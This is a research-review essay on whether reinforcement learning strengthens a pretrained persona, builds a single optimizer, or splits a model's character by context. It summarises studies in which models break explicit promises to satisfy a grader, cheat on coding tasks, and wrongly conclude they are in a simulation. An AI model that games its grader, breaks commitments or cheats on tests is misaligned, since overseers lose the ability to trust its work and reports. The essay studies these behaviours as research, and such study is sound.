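One possible test is to find cases where the likely continuation differs from the one the model prefers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports such an experiment at Anthropic. The prompt was written in the user's voice and promised the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. After the words "it came up" in the user's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it systematically favoured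 the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

Something other than neutral prediction therefore influenced the fine-tuned model's output, but it could have been a heuristic for avoiding text that leads to serious harm. The same model also changed the subject when given the beginning of instructions for making anthrax. To show optimization, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with two harmless tasks and find that the model favours whichever outcome serves some consistent goal.

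### Light RL as strengthening a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues holds that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires modelling the people in it. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, any goals belong mainly to that character rather than to the network simulating it.

The best evidence comes from how models generalize. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, this broad change doesn't occur, even though the model learns to write essentially the same code. This makes sense if training changes what sort of character the model plays, since only unrequested sabotage suggests malice. In GPT-4o, a feature that drives this change is also active on quotations from morally questionable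 characters in ordinary text. But much of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so we can infer less from it about RL.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect something similar from RL. Among the many ways to solve a new task, RL on a model's own outputs tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can move much further away. But small changes in output probabilities could matter if they affect a few important decisions.

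*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small chat model rated its own answers during 600 steps of GRPO. All 60 runs started from the same model, and each ended up with a somewhat different personality. One became a Party loyalist, and another claimed human-like feelings. A short RL run can evidently bring out very different characters, though one run ended in hyphenated word salad rather than a recognizable character.

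### Heavy RL as building an optimizer

The LessWrong post *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, by the user humanityfirst (April 2026), argues that this picture fails under strong RL. In its example, a model has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob and helpful Alice. Supervised fine-tuning makes Bob and Alice more likely without erasing Larry, and weak RL may do much the same. But strong RL favours whatever earns reward, whether or not any person would behave that way. For this reason, humanityfirst expects strong RL to produce more "optimizer-like cognition", but leaves open where the change happens.

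In an older forum discussion, one commenter guessed that a little RL boosts some simulated characters over others, and that with enough RL, either an agent forms from pieces of these characters or one character grows until it absorbs the rest.

The April post's main evidence is that written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful under strong RL. This is weak evidence for an optimizer, because Yu and colleagues found that reasoning also became vague on tasks the model could do just as well without it. The text may deteriorate simply because it no longer helps the model do the task.

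Better evidence comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards (the grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The measure was

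gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

The leadership held the opposite preference each time, because in early tests models inferred one authority's wishes from another's.

The models came from different stages of the RL run that trained o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, a model had to break an explicit promise in order to complete a coding task:

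| Stage of RL | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences in coding style also tended to become more influential during RL, while the balance between other authorities changed little.

A single fixed aim, pleasing the grader, would explain this well, with the content of that aim depending on the model's beliefs. But the experiment doesn't show that the model searches for ways to please the grader, since the model could be following a learned rule to do whatever the grader prefers. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

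The finding may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. o3 probably went through much more RL than Olmo 3, which could explain the difference.

### Heavy RL as splitting characters by context

The forum post *RL creates split personas* suggests that heavy RL divides a model instead of unifying it. If some coding tasks reward cheating, training on them teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like these. Training on other tasks undoes the general lesson but leaves much of the narrower one. The model then behaves well in conversation but cheats on hard coding tasks.

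Its beliefs can split in the same way. The post cites an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if done on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. If such conclusions lead to reward, RL can strengthen them whether or not they are true. That would support Shah's objection, since neither the goal nor the beliefs would be separate from the context. The post presents no new experiments.

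### Observations that would separate the pictures

| Picture | Would favour it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| RL strengthens a character from pretraining | New behaviour brings along other traits of a recognizable character, and the base model already has the features behind it | A stable aim that no character in the training text would have |
| RL builds a single optimizer | One aim predicts choices in unrelated settings, and more so as RL continues | The aim changes with superficial features of the task |
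| RL splits characters by context | An aim predicts choices only in settings that resemble the RL tasks | The same aim appears in settings unlike any RL task |

The grader test can't distinguish between the last two rows if it is run only on coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues tested mainly coding tasks. Researchers could repeat the test on the base model and at several stages of one RL run, using coding tasks, ordinary conversation and tasks unlike anything in training. A larger gap on all three as training went on would be evidence for a single aim, while a gap that grew only on coding tasks would be evidence for a split.

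To connect the aim to a search, researchers would have to find where the model compares options and change how it scores them. If changing the scoring redirected the model's choices in many settings, the model would have a separable objective. Researchers would also need to check that the search controls the output, since Leela's last layers sometimes override its look-ahead.
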